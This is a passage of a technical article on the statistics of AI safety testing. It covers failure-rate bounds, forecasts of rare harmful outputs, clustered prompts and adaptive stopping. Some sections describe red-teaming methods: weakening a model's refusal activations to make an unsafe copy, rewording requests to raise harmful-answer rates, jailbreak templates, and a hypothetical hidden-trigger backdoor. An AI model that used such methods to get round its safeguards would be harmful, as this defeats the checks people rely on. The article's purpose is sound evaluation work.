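Each time the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, the tester needs about ten times as many trials. None of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined meets either standard at a failure rate of 0.1%, because the largest has only 2,100 prompts. Kaur assumed these failure rates, so the table describes what a test of a given size can do, not how safe any model is.

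The evidence needed for release depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start at O, Kaur's rule is to release only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O). With even odds and L = 100, the ratio must be at most 0.01. A clean run then needs 915 trials to meet this threshold for a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean run can't halve the odds for failure rates below about 1 in 72,000.

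Kaur points out that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure, and doesn't conclude that benchmarks are worthless. When the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate, since a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials. When the candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54, and is stronger evidence than a clean run.

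### Fitting a curve to extreme shuffles

Geneticists have a similar problem with small p-values. By the rule of thumb in *EPEPT* (Knijnenburg, Lin and colleagues, 2011), the number of permutations needed to estimate a p-value by counting is about ten divided by that p-value. A p-value of one in a million therefore takes about ten million permutations, which may be impossible when each one is slow to compute.

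Counting also throws information away. If the real result is 15 and none of 10,000 shuffles beats it, b is zero whether the largest shuffled result was 11 or 14.9, but the second case is much weaker evidence of a real effect. Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues (2009), in *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values*, use the sizes of the largest shuffled results to estimate how often a still larger one would occur:

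1. Count the shuffles that do at least as well as the real result. If there are ten or more, use the raw proportion. Otherwise, continue.
2. Take the 250 largest shuffled results, and set a threshold just below them.
3. Subtract the threshold from each, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the differences. This is a family of curves for the tails of distributions, with one parameter for scale and one for shape.
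4. Test whether the curve fits. If it does not, drop the ten smallest of the 250 and try again.
5. Multiply the share of shuffles above the threshold by the fitted probability of going as far beyond it as the real result does.

Suppose the threshold is 5, the scale is 1 and the real result is 15. Of the 10,000 shuffles, 250 (2.5%) are above the threshold, and the largest is about 11. If the shape parameter is zero, the tail is exponential and the p-value is 0.025 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 900,000. With 10,000 shuffles, the add-one formula cannot give a p-value below 1 in 10,001.

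But the p-value depends heavily on the shape. If the shape is 0.1 instead of zero, the p-value rises to 1 in 41,000. If it is −0.1, the fitted curve ends exactly at 15, and the p-value is zero. With 250 points the standard error of the shape is about 0.06, so errors this large are not unusual. Knijnenburg and colleagues chose as many as 250 points because small errors in the parameters can have a huge effect far beyond the data.

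They tested the method on seven distributions for which they could calculate the correct p-value. They measured how many permutations it and counting each needed for at least half of the estimates to be within roughly a factor of three of the truth, which is good enough for ranking genes but may not be for a result close to a significance threshold. For a normal distribution and a true p-value of 1 in 100,000, the method needed about 62,000 permutations, compared with 260,000 for counting. The saving was much greater for distributions with heavier tails.

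The zeros are awkward because adding one was partly meant to avoid them. In *permApprox*, Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two groups of 50, using 1,000 permutations per comparison, and the 2009 method gave a p-value of exactly zero in nearly half of them. Their version prevents zeros by forcing the fitted curve to extend past the real result by a safety margin. In that simulation, its p-values were closer to the correct ones than those of four other methods. But they still tended to be too large in big samples, and the formula for the margin contains constants that Peschel and colleagues chose through simulations. The p-value for a very extreme result therefore depends partly on how far past that result the analyst requires the curve to extend.

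### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A pass also doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. A model may pass a single trial on each of two prompts even though it fails on one once in 100 answers and on the other once in a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden difference to predict failures that a test has not yet produced. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own Claude models. Their Gumbel-tail method has five steps:

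1. Draw m prompts from the same source as the live prompts.
2. For each prompt, estimate q, the probability that the model's answer to it is a failure.
3. Convert each q to a score, s = −log(−log q). The score rises with q and spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, compute S, the share of prompts that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, log S = c − a × s.
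5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the expected number of live prompts. This gives a score of (c + log n)/a, which converts back to a probability through q = exp(−exp(−s)).

The result is a forecast of the highest failure probability among n live prompts. The line means that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, log q shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line gives a failure probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

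| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the tester ran each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that live use will include a prompt on which the model fails once in every 60 answers.

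The tester can also use the line to estimate the chance of at least one failure in live use, which may be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

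The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by more than 3.5 on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but they matter for a model that answers billions of prompts. For forecasts about 10,000 prompts, increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 140 to 19.

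A forecast that is too low a third of the time is a best guess and not a 95% upper bound.

In most of these experiments, a "failure" was one particular harmful sentence, such as a one-line recipe for chlorine gas. Computing the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model takes little compute, but there are many other ways to give the same recipe. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled answers and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5, but the experiment took at least a million answers, with at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts.

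The forecasts also depend on assumptions that the test data can't fully check:

- **The source stays the same.** Jones and colleagues studied only a growing number of prompts, not a change in what people ask. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers would break this assumption.
- **The line stays straight.** Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with the steady improvement of language models as training grows. A line that stays straight forever also implies that some prompt will eventually make the model fail almost every time, so the method can't detect a ceiling on the risk.
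- **The top ten prompts are already in the tail.** If the riskiest live prompts are of a kind that the test never sampled, the ten highest scores say nothing about them.

### Measuring rare answers with an unsafe copy

The method needs good estimates of very small probabilities, and repeated sampling is a slow way to get them. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 tries will produce at least one only about 5% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe copy of the model, sample from it, and correct for the difference between the two.

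The copy is made by weakening the pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing requests. A judge model marks each of the copy's answers as harmful or not. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers.

Suppose the copy gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 1 in 10,000, the correct rate for the original.

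In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the copy close to the original. They adjust how strongly they weaken refusals, how much of the original model to mix in, and when to switch back to the original partway through an answer. Their estimates then matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

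Their results also show that checking one answer per prompt can miss many failures. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

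Small changes in wording can also change the estimated failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. In one example, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. The 19% came from the worst of the 25 versions, so it isn't typical, but a precise estimate for one prompt may still be a poor guide to another prompt with the same meaning.

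Like the raw proportion, the importance sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions. But if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe copy rarely does, most runs will miss those failures and give an estimate that is too low. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't apply it to a commercial model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

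They then used their estimates to predict risk on new prompts. If F is the share of test prompts with a failure probability at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the limit is 1 − Fⁿ. If 1% of the test prompts exceed it, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 63%. When they used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the other 70%, the predictions were accurate. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could fall on both sides, which makes prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests.

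This calculation doesn't extrapolate beyond the data, so it has the same weakness as b/m. If no test prompt exceeds the limit, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts. To predict a risk above zero, the tester has to assume something about the tail, as Jones and colleagues do.

### The price of extrapolation

The add-one p-value requires exchangeability and the Clopper–Pearson bound requires independent trials from a fixed source, but both are valid whatever the shape of the tail. An estimate extrapolated from a fitted curve can be much more informative, but it lacks this guarantee. Testing the fit doesn't restore the guarantee, because the test can only check the part of the curve where there are data.

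Geneticists can check an extrapolated p-value by running more shuffles. Knijnenburg and colleagues ran more than three billion shuffles for some yeast genes to find the correct p-values. A tester forecasting a model's behaviour over a billion live prompts usually can't run a billion prompts first. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of the riskiest prompt only up to 90,000 prompts, and reaching a billion means extending the line across four more powers of ten.

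Suppose a model has a hidden trigger, a rare phrase that always makes it fail, and the phrase appears in 1 in 10,000 live prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts will include no prompt with the phrase about 90% of the time. The trigger doesn't affect the failure probabilities of the other prompts, so the Gumbel-tail forecast will then be the same as for a model without a trigger. But in 100,000 live prompts, the phrase will cause about ten failures. If the 1,000 trials had no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30%. That bound is still valid, but it is 30 times the failure rate from the trigger, which makes it too loose to reveal the trigger.

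## Prompts drawn from a shared pool

A 95% upper bound of 0.30% after 1,000 clean trials assumes that the trials are independent draws from the source. In practice, testers draw from a finite list, which often contains many variations on a few ideas. They may run each prompt several times, and they usually give the same prompts to one model after another. Selecting and reusing prompts in these ways makes the trials dependent.

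### A finite pool

Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from a pool of 3,000 and sees no failures. The draws are exchangeable but not independent. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the tester can calculate exactly how many failing prompts the pool might still contain.

If K of the 3,000 prompts fail, C(3000−K, 300) of the C(3000, 300) possible samples contain none of them. The probability of a clean run is therefore C(3000−K, 300) / C(3000, 300), which comes from the hypergeometric distribution for draws without replacement. This probability is 5.2% for K = 28 and 4.6% for K = 29, so the 95% upper bound is 28 failing prompts, or 0.93% of the pool.

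The formula for independent trials gives almost the same answer here, but the two diverge as the sample takes up more of the pool.

| Clean trials | Most failing prompts in the pool, hypergeometric bound | Same, treating trials as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 28 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 2 |

A tester who has run all 3,000 prompts has nothing left to infer about the pool, but the formula for independent trials still allows for two failures.

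Many models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. For these models, the hypergeometric bound applies only to the failures that a single pass through the whole pool would have produced. The 0.99% bound still holds for the average failure rate over the pool, because drawing without replacement never makes a sample with no failures more likely than independent draws would.

These bounds depend only on the random draw, so they hold regardless of what the prompts are about or how the staff wrote them. The bounds would not be guaranteed if a tester instead ran the first 300 prompts in the file.

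### From the pool to live use

A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the pool its prompts came from. Applying that bound to live use requires the further assumption that the pool represents live use. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that fails only on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of live use. Such a model will probably pass the test and then fail almost every user.

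A bound on the pool's failure rate also gives a bound for live use if we assume a limit on how much the pool under-represents any kind of prompt. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in live use as in the pool, the live failure rate is at most c times the pool's. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 messages in a bank's test pool (1%) are in Spanish, while 20% of its customers write in Spanish. Then c is at least 20, and a bound of 0.93% on the pool becomes at least 18.7% for live use. The bound of 0.93% corresponds to 28 failing messages in the pool. These might all be Spanish, in which case the chatbot would fail on 28 of every 30 Spanish messages.

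Running all 30 Spanish messages would settle that particular worry with little effort. But the bank can only do this for differences someone has thought of. Language is easy to check, but it might not occur to anyone to check for a habit such as pasting in long email threads.

Kaur also tried to measure the gap by comparing two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but about 0.06 against the real queries. This difference is unsurprising because most people don't ask chatbots for harmful things. As Kaur points out, LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attackers' requests. No large public collection of such requests seems to exist.

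Sometimes the tester runs the whole pool. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in an election test, which the company wrote "based on patterns we see in real use". The choice of prompts adds no sampling error to the result for those 300 requests. For harmful election requests in general, the bound is 0.99% if the 300 behave like independent draws from what users ask. If the company wrote them from a few dozen patterns, the bound could be several times higher.

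### Families of similar prompts

Writers of test prompts often start from a template and change the details, or ask a language model for ten rewordings of each request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version adds less information than a new request would. The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

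Suppose there are G families with k prompts each, so that m = Gk. A failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0. Each score has variance σ² = θ(1−θ), two scores from the same family have correlation ρ, and scores from different families are independent.

1. A family's total score has variance kσ² + k(k−1)ρσ². The first part comes from the k scores themselves and the second from the k(k−1) ordered pairs.
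2. The families are independent, so the variance of the total over all G families is G times as large.
3. Dividing the total by m gives the observed failure rate, and divides the variance by m². The result is (σ²/m) × (1 + (k−1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance for m independent trials. The second, 1 + (k−1)ρ, is the design effect. It is 1 if the prompts in a family are unrelated and k if they always agree. Even weak agreement matters when families are large. In Kaur's examples, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25.

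At the extreme, the tester's 300 prompts might be 30 families of ten, with every prompt in a family always giving the same result. The test then amounts to 30 trials with each result counted ten times. The add-one figure for a clean run rises from 1/301 (0.33%) to 1/31 (3.2%), and the 95% upper bound rises from 0.99% to 9.5%.

Real families can come close to this. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *EU-Agent-Bench*, tested whether AI agents break EU law while carrying out innocent requests. They wrote 60 requests by hand, expanded them to 600 by rewording, and ran each one ten times. For Qwen3 8B, a small open model, they report a standard 95% interval of 49.5% to 55.9% for the share of runs in which the agent stayed within the law. The 95% interval that allows for clustering is 44.5% to 60.8%.

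For six of the seven models, the clustered interval is between 2.5 and 3 times as wide as the standard one. If each cluster is one original request with its ten versions, the design effect is between about 6 and 9, so the 600 requests were worth roughly 70 to 100 independent ones. (The seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has the same interval in both columns. It is as wide as the other models' clustered intervals, so the standard one is probably a copying error.)

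Rewording also made some runs unusable. In the worst category, only about 30% of runs on the expanded set called the tool that the test was about, and Lichkovski and colleagues had to discard the rest.

### Rare failures and the beta-binomial model

The design effect describes a variance, which is not quite what a tester needs after a run with no failures. Kaur advises against dividing 300 by the design effect and putting the result, an "effective" sample of 157.9, into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula is for a whole number of independent trials.

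The beta-binomial model deals with the families directly. Each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(a, c) distribution whose mean a/(a+c) is the overall rate θ. Given that rate, the family's prompts fail independently. The correlation within a family is ρ = 1/(a+c+1), so a small ρ means that all families have nearly the same rate, and a ρ near 1 means that the model fails on almost all of a family or almost none of it. The probability that a family of k prompts has no failures is

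(c/(a+c)) × ((c+1)/(a+c+1)) × … × ((c+k−1)/(a+c+k−1))

Raising this to the power of 30 gives the probability that all 30 families are clean. The 95% upper bound is the θ at which that probability is 5%.

| Correlation within families (ρ) | Design effect | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes all 300 | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 12.2% | 1.42% |
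| 0.3 | 3.7 | 27.2% | 2.29% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 41.4% | 3.38% |
| 1 | 10 | 74.0% | 9.50% |

With ρ = 0.1, the shortcut that Kaur warns against would give 1.88% instead of 1.42%. It errs on the cautious side here, but the beta-binomial calculation is hardly more work.

The tester also has to know ρ, which is the harder problem. A clean run provides no information about ρ, since 300 passes look the same whether the families agree strongly or not at all. The tester has to estimate it from another run that had failures, perhaps on an earlier model, and the new model may not fail in the same way.

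Without a credible estimate, the tester can fall back on the bound of 9.5%, which holds for any amount of agreement within families, provided that the families are independent draws. A whole family can pass only if its first prompt passes, which has probability 1−θ, so the probability that all 30 families pass is at most (1−θ)^30.

A tester with a budget of 300 trials should therefore spread them over 300 families if possible. One prompt from each gives a bound of 0.99%, and the tester doesn't need to know ρ. Ten prompts from each of 30 families can never give a lower bound than that, and may give one nearly ten times higher. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of influence operations with 16 scenarios, each used to generate ten conversations. If a model behaved well in all 160, the bound would be 1.9% if the conversations were independent, but 17% if those from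 the same scenario always had the same outcome.

### Resampling whole families

When a test does produce failures, the tester can estimate the uncertainty without assuming a beta distribution or any particular ρ. The method is a bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the data in hand. The software library by Chandrahas includes a version that draws whole clusters:

1. Draw 30 families at random from the 30 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
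2. Keep all ten results from each family drawn, and compute the failure rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the 95th percentile of the rates as an upper bound.

Suppose the model failed on every prompt in three families and on no others, for a failure rate of 10%. Resampling families gives an upper bound of 20%. Resampling the 300 prompts individually would break up the families and give an upper bound of about 13%.

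This method has two weaknesses in safety testing. First, after a clean run every resample is also clean, so the bound is 0%, the same false certainty that the standard interval gives. Second, 30 families is a small sample for estimating how much families vary. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50 clusters for a related method, clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer clusters.

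### Finding the families in the text

Public benchmarks rarely list which prompts belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the families from the prompts' text. They use a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm then groups prompts whose embeddings are close.

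The algorithm takes the number of groups as an input. Llewellyn and colleagues try many numbers and give more weight to groupings under which the observed test results are more probable, assuming that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. They then average the groups' success rates, counting each group equally.

They tried this on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Each set had between 36 and 64 prompts, and two models with 2.8 billion parameters answered every prompt 25 times. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For a clean run of 300, factors in this range would raise the 95% bound from 0.99% to between 1.3% and 5.4%. Their method also predicted held-out results better than the same statistical model did without groups, and on most of the attack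 sets it did nearly as well as a version that used groups labelled by people.

On an attack that tries to make a model print control codes for a computer terminal, the standard interval for one model's rate was 22% to 40%, around an estimate of 31%. The new method gave 24% to 28%, around 26%. Allowing for dependence would normally widen an interval, but this one became much narrower, probably because the calculation includes uncertainty about the success rate within each group but not about which groups ended up in the benchmark. The new interval describes this pool of attacks, and a tester who wants to generalise to new kinds of attack needs a wider one.

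Counting each group equally also changes the quantity being estimated. If 40 of 50 prompts are rewordings of one attack that always works and the other ten are unrelated attacks that never do, the raw success rate is 80% and the average over groups is 9%. Both figures are correct, but the raw rate describes a random prompt from the pool, while the group average describes a random type of attack, and live use may resemble neither.

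Similar meaning is also an imperfect proxy for similar outcomes. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so prompts that an embedding places together may behave very differently. The opposite error seems just as possible. If one jailbreak template is wrapped around 50 unrelated topics, an embedding model could sort the prompts into 50 families even if they all succeed or fail together.

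### A judge that scores every trial

Some sources of error affect all the trials at once. If a single AI judge scores every answer and is too lenient, all 300 results are biased in the same direction. The whole test is then one family in the design effect formula, so k = m. The effective number of trials is m/(1 + (m−1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.01, 300 trials are equivalent to about 75 independent ones, and 30,000 trials to just under 100.

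*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the sources of error in scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three AI judges scored 141 answers from four models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions mattered very little. In simulations, standard 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals shrank while the error shared across items stayed the same size.

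Adding judges can help with this problem, which adding prompts can't fix. Messing projects that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. Averaging over judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, and only a comparison with trusted human labels would reveal that.

### Several answers to each prompt

Five answers to the same prompt form one family. An early example from Anthropic shows how easily prompts and answers get mixed up in counting. The 2023 model card for Claude 2 covered 328 held-out prompts and, according to Kaur, reported four cases in which the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so it had scored 1,640 answers in all.

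With prompts as the unit, b = 4 and m = 328. The raw proportion is 1.2%, the add-one figure is 5/329, or 1.5%, and the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur considers this result informative. However, it measures the share of prompts that led to trouble, while users receive answers, and the number of harmful answers is missing. If a prompt counted as a case whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, there could have been between four and 20 harmful answers, for an observed rate per answer of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts caused trouble in about half of its answers.

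Someone who took b from the prompts and m from the answers would get 5/1,641, or 0.30%. That number has no clear meaning.

When a run has no failures, b is zero however the trials are counted, but m is still ambiguous. If a model gave five safe answers to each of 300 prompts, the tester might claim 1,500 trials and a bound of 0.20%, but the bound that holds regardless of how strongly the five answers agree is still 0.99%. Further answers to the same prompts also add less and less information. With a correlation of 0.5, five answers to each of 300 prompts are equivalent to 500 independent trials, and a hundred answers to each are equivalent to 594. The total cannot exceed 600, however many answers are sampled.

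Repeated runs are now routine, and recent reports state the counts more clearly. Anthropic ran each of 61 harmful coding requests ten times on Claude Haiku 5.5. The model refused 84.3% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The standard error of Haiku's rate is 1.5 percentage points if the 610 runs are independent and 4.7 points if each request always gives the same result. The two models differ by about half a request out of 61, which is too little to rank them.

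In another of the company's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 54 coding and computer scenarios, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded. That is at most ten successes in 10,800 attempts, a precise result for those scenarios taken together. It gives less assurance about other scenarios. Even if every attempt had failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios with a reliable weakness would be 5.4%, because only 54 were tested.

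### One sample for many models

Developers usually keep one set of prompts and run every new model on it. Suppose ten models all fail on the same 30 prompts in a pool of 3,000. If each model were tested on its own random draw of 300 prompts, each would have a 4.2% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that all ten would show none is less than one in ten trillion. If all ten models are tested on the same 300 prompts, that chance is 4.2%, because a draw that misses the 30 bad prompts misses them for every model. Ten clean results on shared prompts may therefore be no stronger evidence about the pool than one clean result.

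Sharing prompts helps when comparing models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and some noise. Every model that answers a question gets the same question effect, so it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The effect remains in each model's own score, so an easy draw of questions can make all the failure rates too low without changing the ranking.

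The tests between pairs of models also depend on one another, since each model appears in several. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and ran all six pairwise tests at the 5% level. At least one test gave a false alarm in 19.2% of the simulations, compared with the 26.5% expected from six independent tests, so the dependence lowered the rate but left it far above 5%. A Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%. On real data from six open models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and three after.

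### One reference sample for many p-values

The same problem arises for the conformal p-value, which ranks a new trial among m reference trials. A bank that monitors its chatbot compares thousands of live answers with one reference sample. If that sample is unusually mild, the p-values of all the ordinary live answers will be too small at once.

Bates and colleagues calculate that, when scores have no ties, the p-values of any two ordinary trials that share a reference sample of m trials have a correlation of exactly 1/(m+2). With 300 reference trials the correlation is only 1/302, but a family of 900 live trials then has a design effect of 1 + 899/302, or almost 4.

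Whether this matters depends on how the tester uses the p-values. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of many p-values to test whether the batch as a whole is unusual, and it assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that when both samples are large and there are three times as many live trials as reference trials, the test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. The rate approaches 50% as the batch grows further relative to the reference sample. They also derive a corrected version of the test.

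The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is not affected in this way. It flags individual trials as suspicious and limits the expected share of false alarms among those it flags. The p-values tend to rise and fall together, but Bates and colleagues prove that the limit still holds under this kind of dependence.

These error rates are averages over reference samples, and a bank has only one. If an alarm goes off when a p-value is at or below 1%, with 300 reference trials and finely graded scores, its long-run false alarm rate follows a Beta(3, 298) distribution across samples. The rate is above 1% for 42% of samples, above 1.5% for 17%, and above 2% for 6%.

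Bates and colleagues' remedy is to raise the p-values so that, for at least a chosen share of reference samples, they are valid at every threshold at once. With that share set at 90% and 1,000 reference trials, one version of the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.10% to 0.46%, and a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%. The adjustment is larger for smaller reference samples. With 300 reference trials, the smallest adjusted p-value is 1.5%, so an alarm at the 1% level could never go off. The bank would need about 460 reference trials to make such an alarm possible, compared with 99 for the ordinary add-one p-value.

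## Tests that change in response to earlier results

Trials can also depend on one another when testing is adaptive, meaning that earlier results influence the rest of the test or which system the tester reports. A tester may stop at the first failure, run more prompts like the one that failed, or report whichever version of the system scored best. This is often a sensible way to find failures, but the add-one formula and the Clopper–Pearson bound assume that the tester fixed m and the source of the prompts in advance. If the tester didn't, the p-value or the bound can be badly wrong.

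### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose a model fails on 1% of independent trials, and the tester stops at the first failure. If that happens on trial t, the tester has seen one failure in t trials and reports 1/t. The average of this figure over many testers is

(θ/(1−θ)) × ln(1/θ)

which is 4.7% for θ = 1%, nearly five times the true rate. The median tester stops at trial 69 and reports 1.4%. But one tester in a hundred sees a failure on the very first trial and reports 100%, and nearly one in ten reports 10% or more. Late failures can't balance these reports, because 1/t never falls below zero. The add-one formula gives 2/(t+1), which averages 7.4%.

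We can still get a valid upper bound on the failure rate when testing stops at the first failure. If that failure comes on trial t, the t−1 trials before it all passed, and the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(t−1)), which is 4.3% for t = 69. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound for one failure in 69 trials is 6.7%, which is also valid but higher than necessary.

Stopping because the results look good is more dangerous. Suppose a developer wants a 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 1%. That takes 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The developer runs 299 trials and stops if all of them pass. Otherwise, the developer continues to 473 trials, and then to 628 if more than one has failed. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first check, 7.6% by the second, and 9.3% by the third.

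### Besag and Clifford's sequential p-value

An analyst running a permutation test can reasonably stop early if five of the first ten shuffles do at least as well as the real result, because another 989 will almost certainly not make it significant. But an analyst who recalculates the add-one p-value after every shuffle, and stops as soon as it falls to 5%, will get false alarms more than 5% of the time. With at most 59 shuffles, the rate is 6.8%.

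Julian Besag and Peter Clifford published a solution in 1991, and *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* reports no earlier one. The analyst chooses two numbers in advance, h and M, and draws shuffles until either h of them do at least as well as the real result or the total reaches M. If the h-th such shuffle is shuffle number t, the p-value is h/t. If the analyst reaches M first, the p-value is the usual (b+1)/(M+1).

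The formula h/t is the add-one formula applied to every shuffle except the last. The last shuffle provides no evidence because the stopping rule guarantees that it is extreme. The t−1 shuffles before it include h−1 extreme ones, so the add-one formula gives ((h−1)+1)/((t−1)+1), or h/t. This p-value is valid because it can be h/t or less only if at most h−1 of the first t−1 shuffles were extreme. Under the null hypothesis, the number of extreme shuffles among those t−1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to t−1, so the probability that it is at most h−1 is h/t.

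With h = 1, the p-value is 1/t, which is a poor estimate of a model's failure rate. It is still a valid p-value because the tail probability u is uniform under the null hypothesis, whereas a model's failure rate is fixed.

Early stopping can save many shuffles. If u is 50% and h is 10, the analyst needs about 20 on average. This would be especially useful in a contamination test, where each shuffle takes a lot of compute. Early stopping also doesn't have to reduce power. At the 5% level, a test with h = 50 and M = 999 makes the same decisions as one that always runs 999 shuffles, because the fixed test can't reject once 50 shuffles have been extreme.

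However, the rule stops early only when the evidence is weak. If the real result beats every shuffle, the analyst has to continue to M. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, remove this restriction by assuming the worst about the shuffles not yet drawn. If b of the first t shuffles were extreme and the analyst stops there, the p-value is

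h/(t + h − b)

An analyst can stop early by calculating the p-value that Besag and Clifford's rule would give if every later shuffle were extreme. With h = 10, meaning that the rule stops at the tenth extreme shuffle, the analyst can reject at the 5% level after 190 shuffles if none was extreme, or after 195 if five were. Under the same worst-case assumption, an analyst with a fixed plan of 999 shuffles would need at least 950 before rejecting.

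### Betting on the next shuffle

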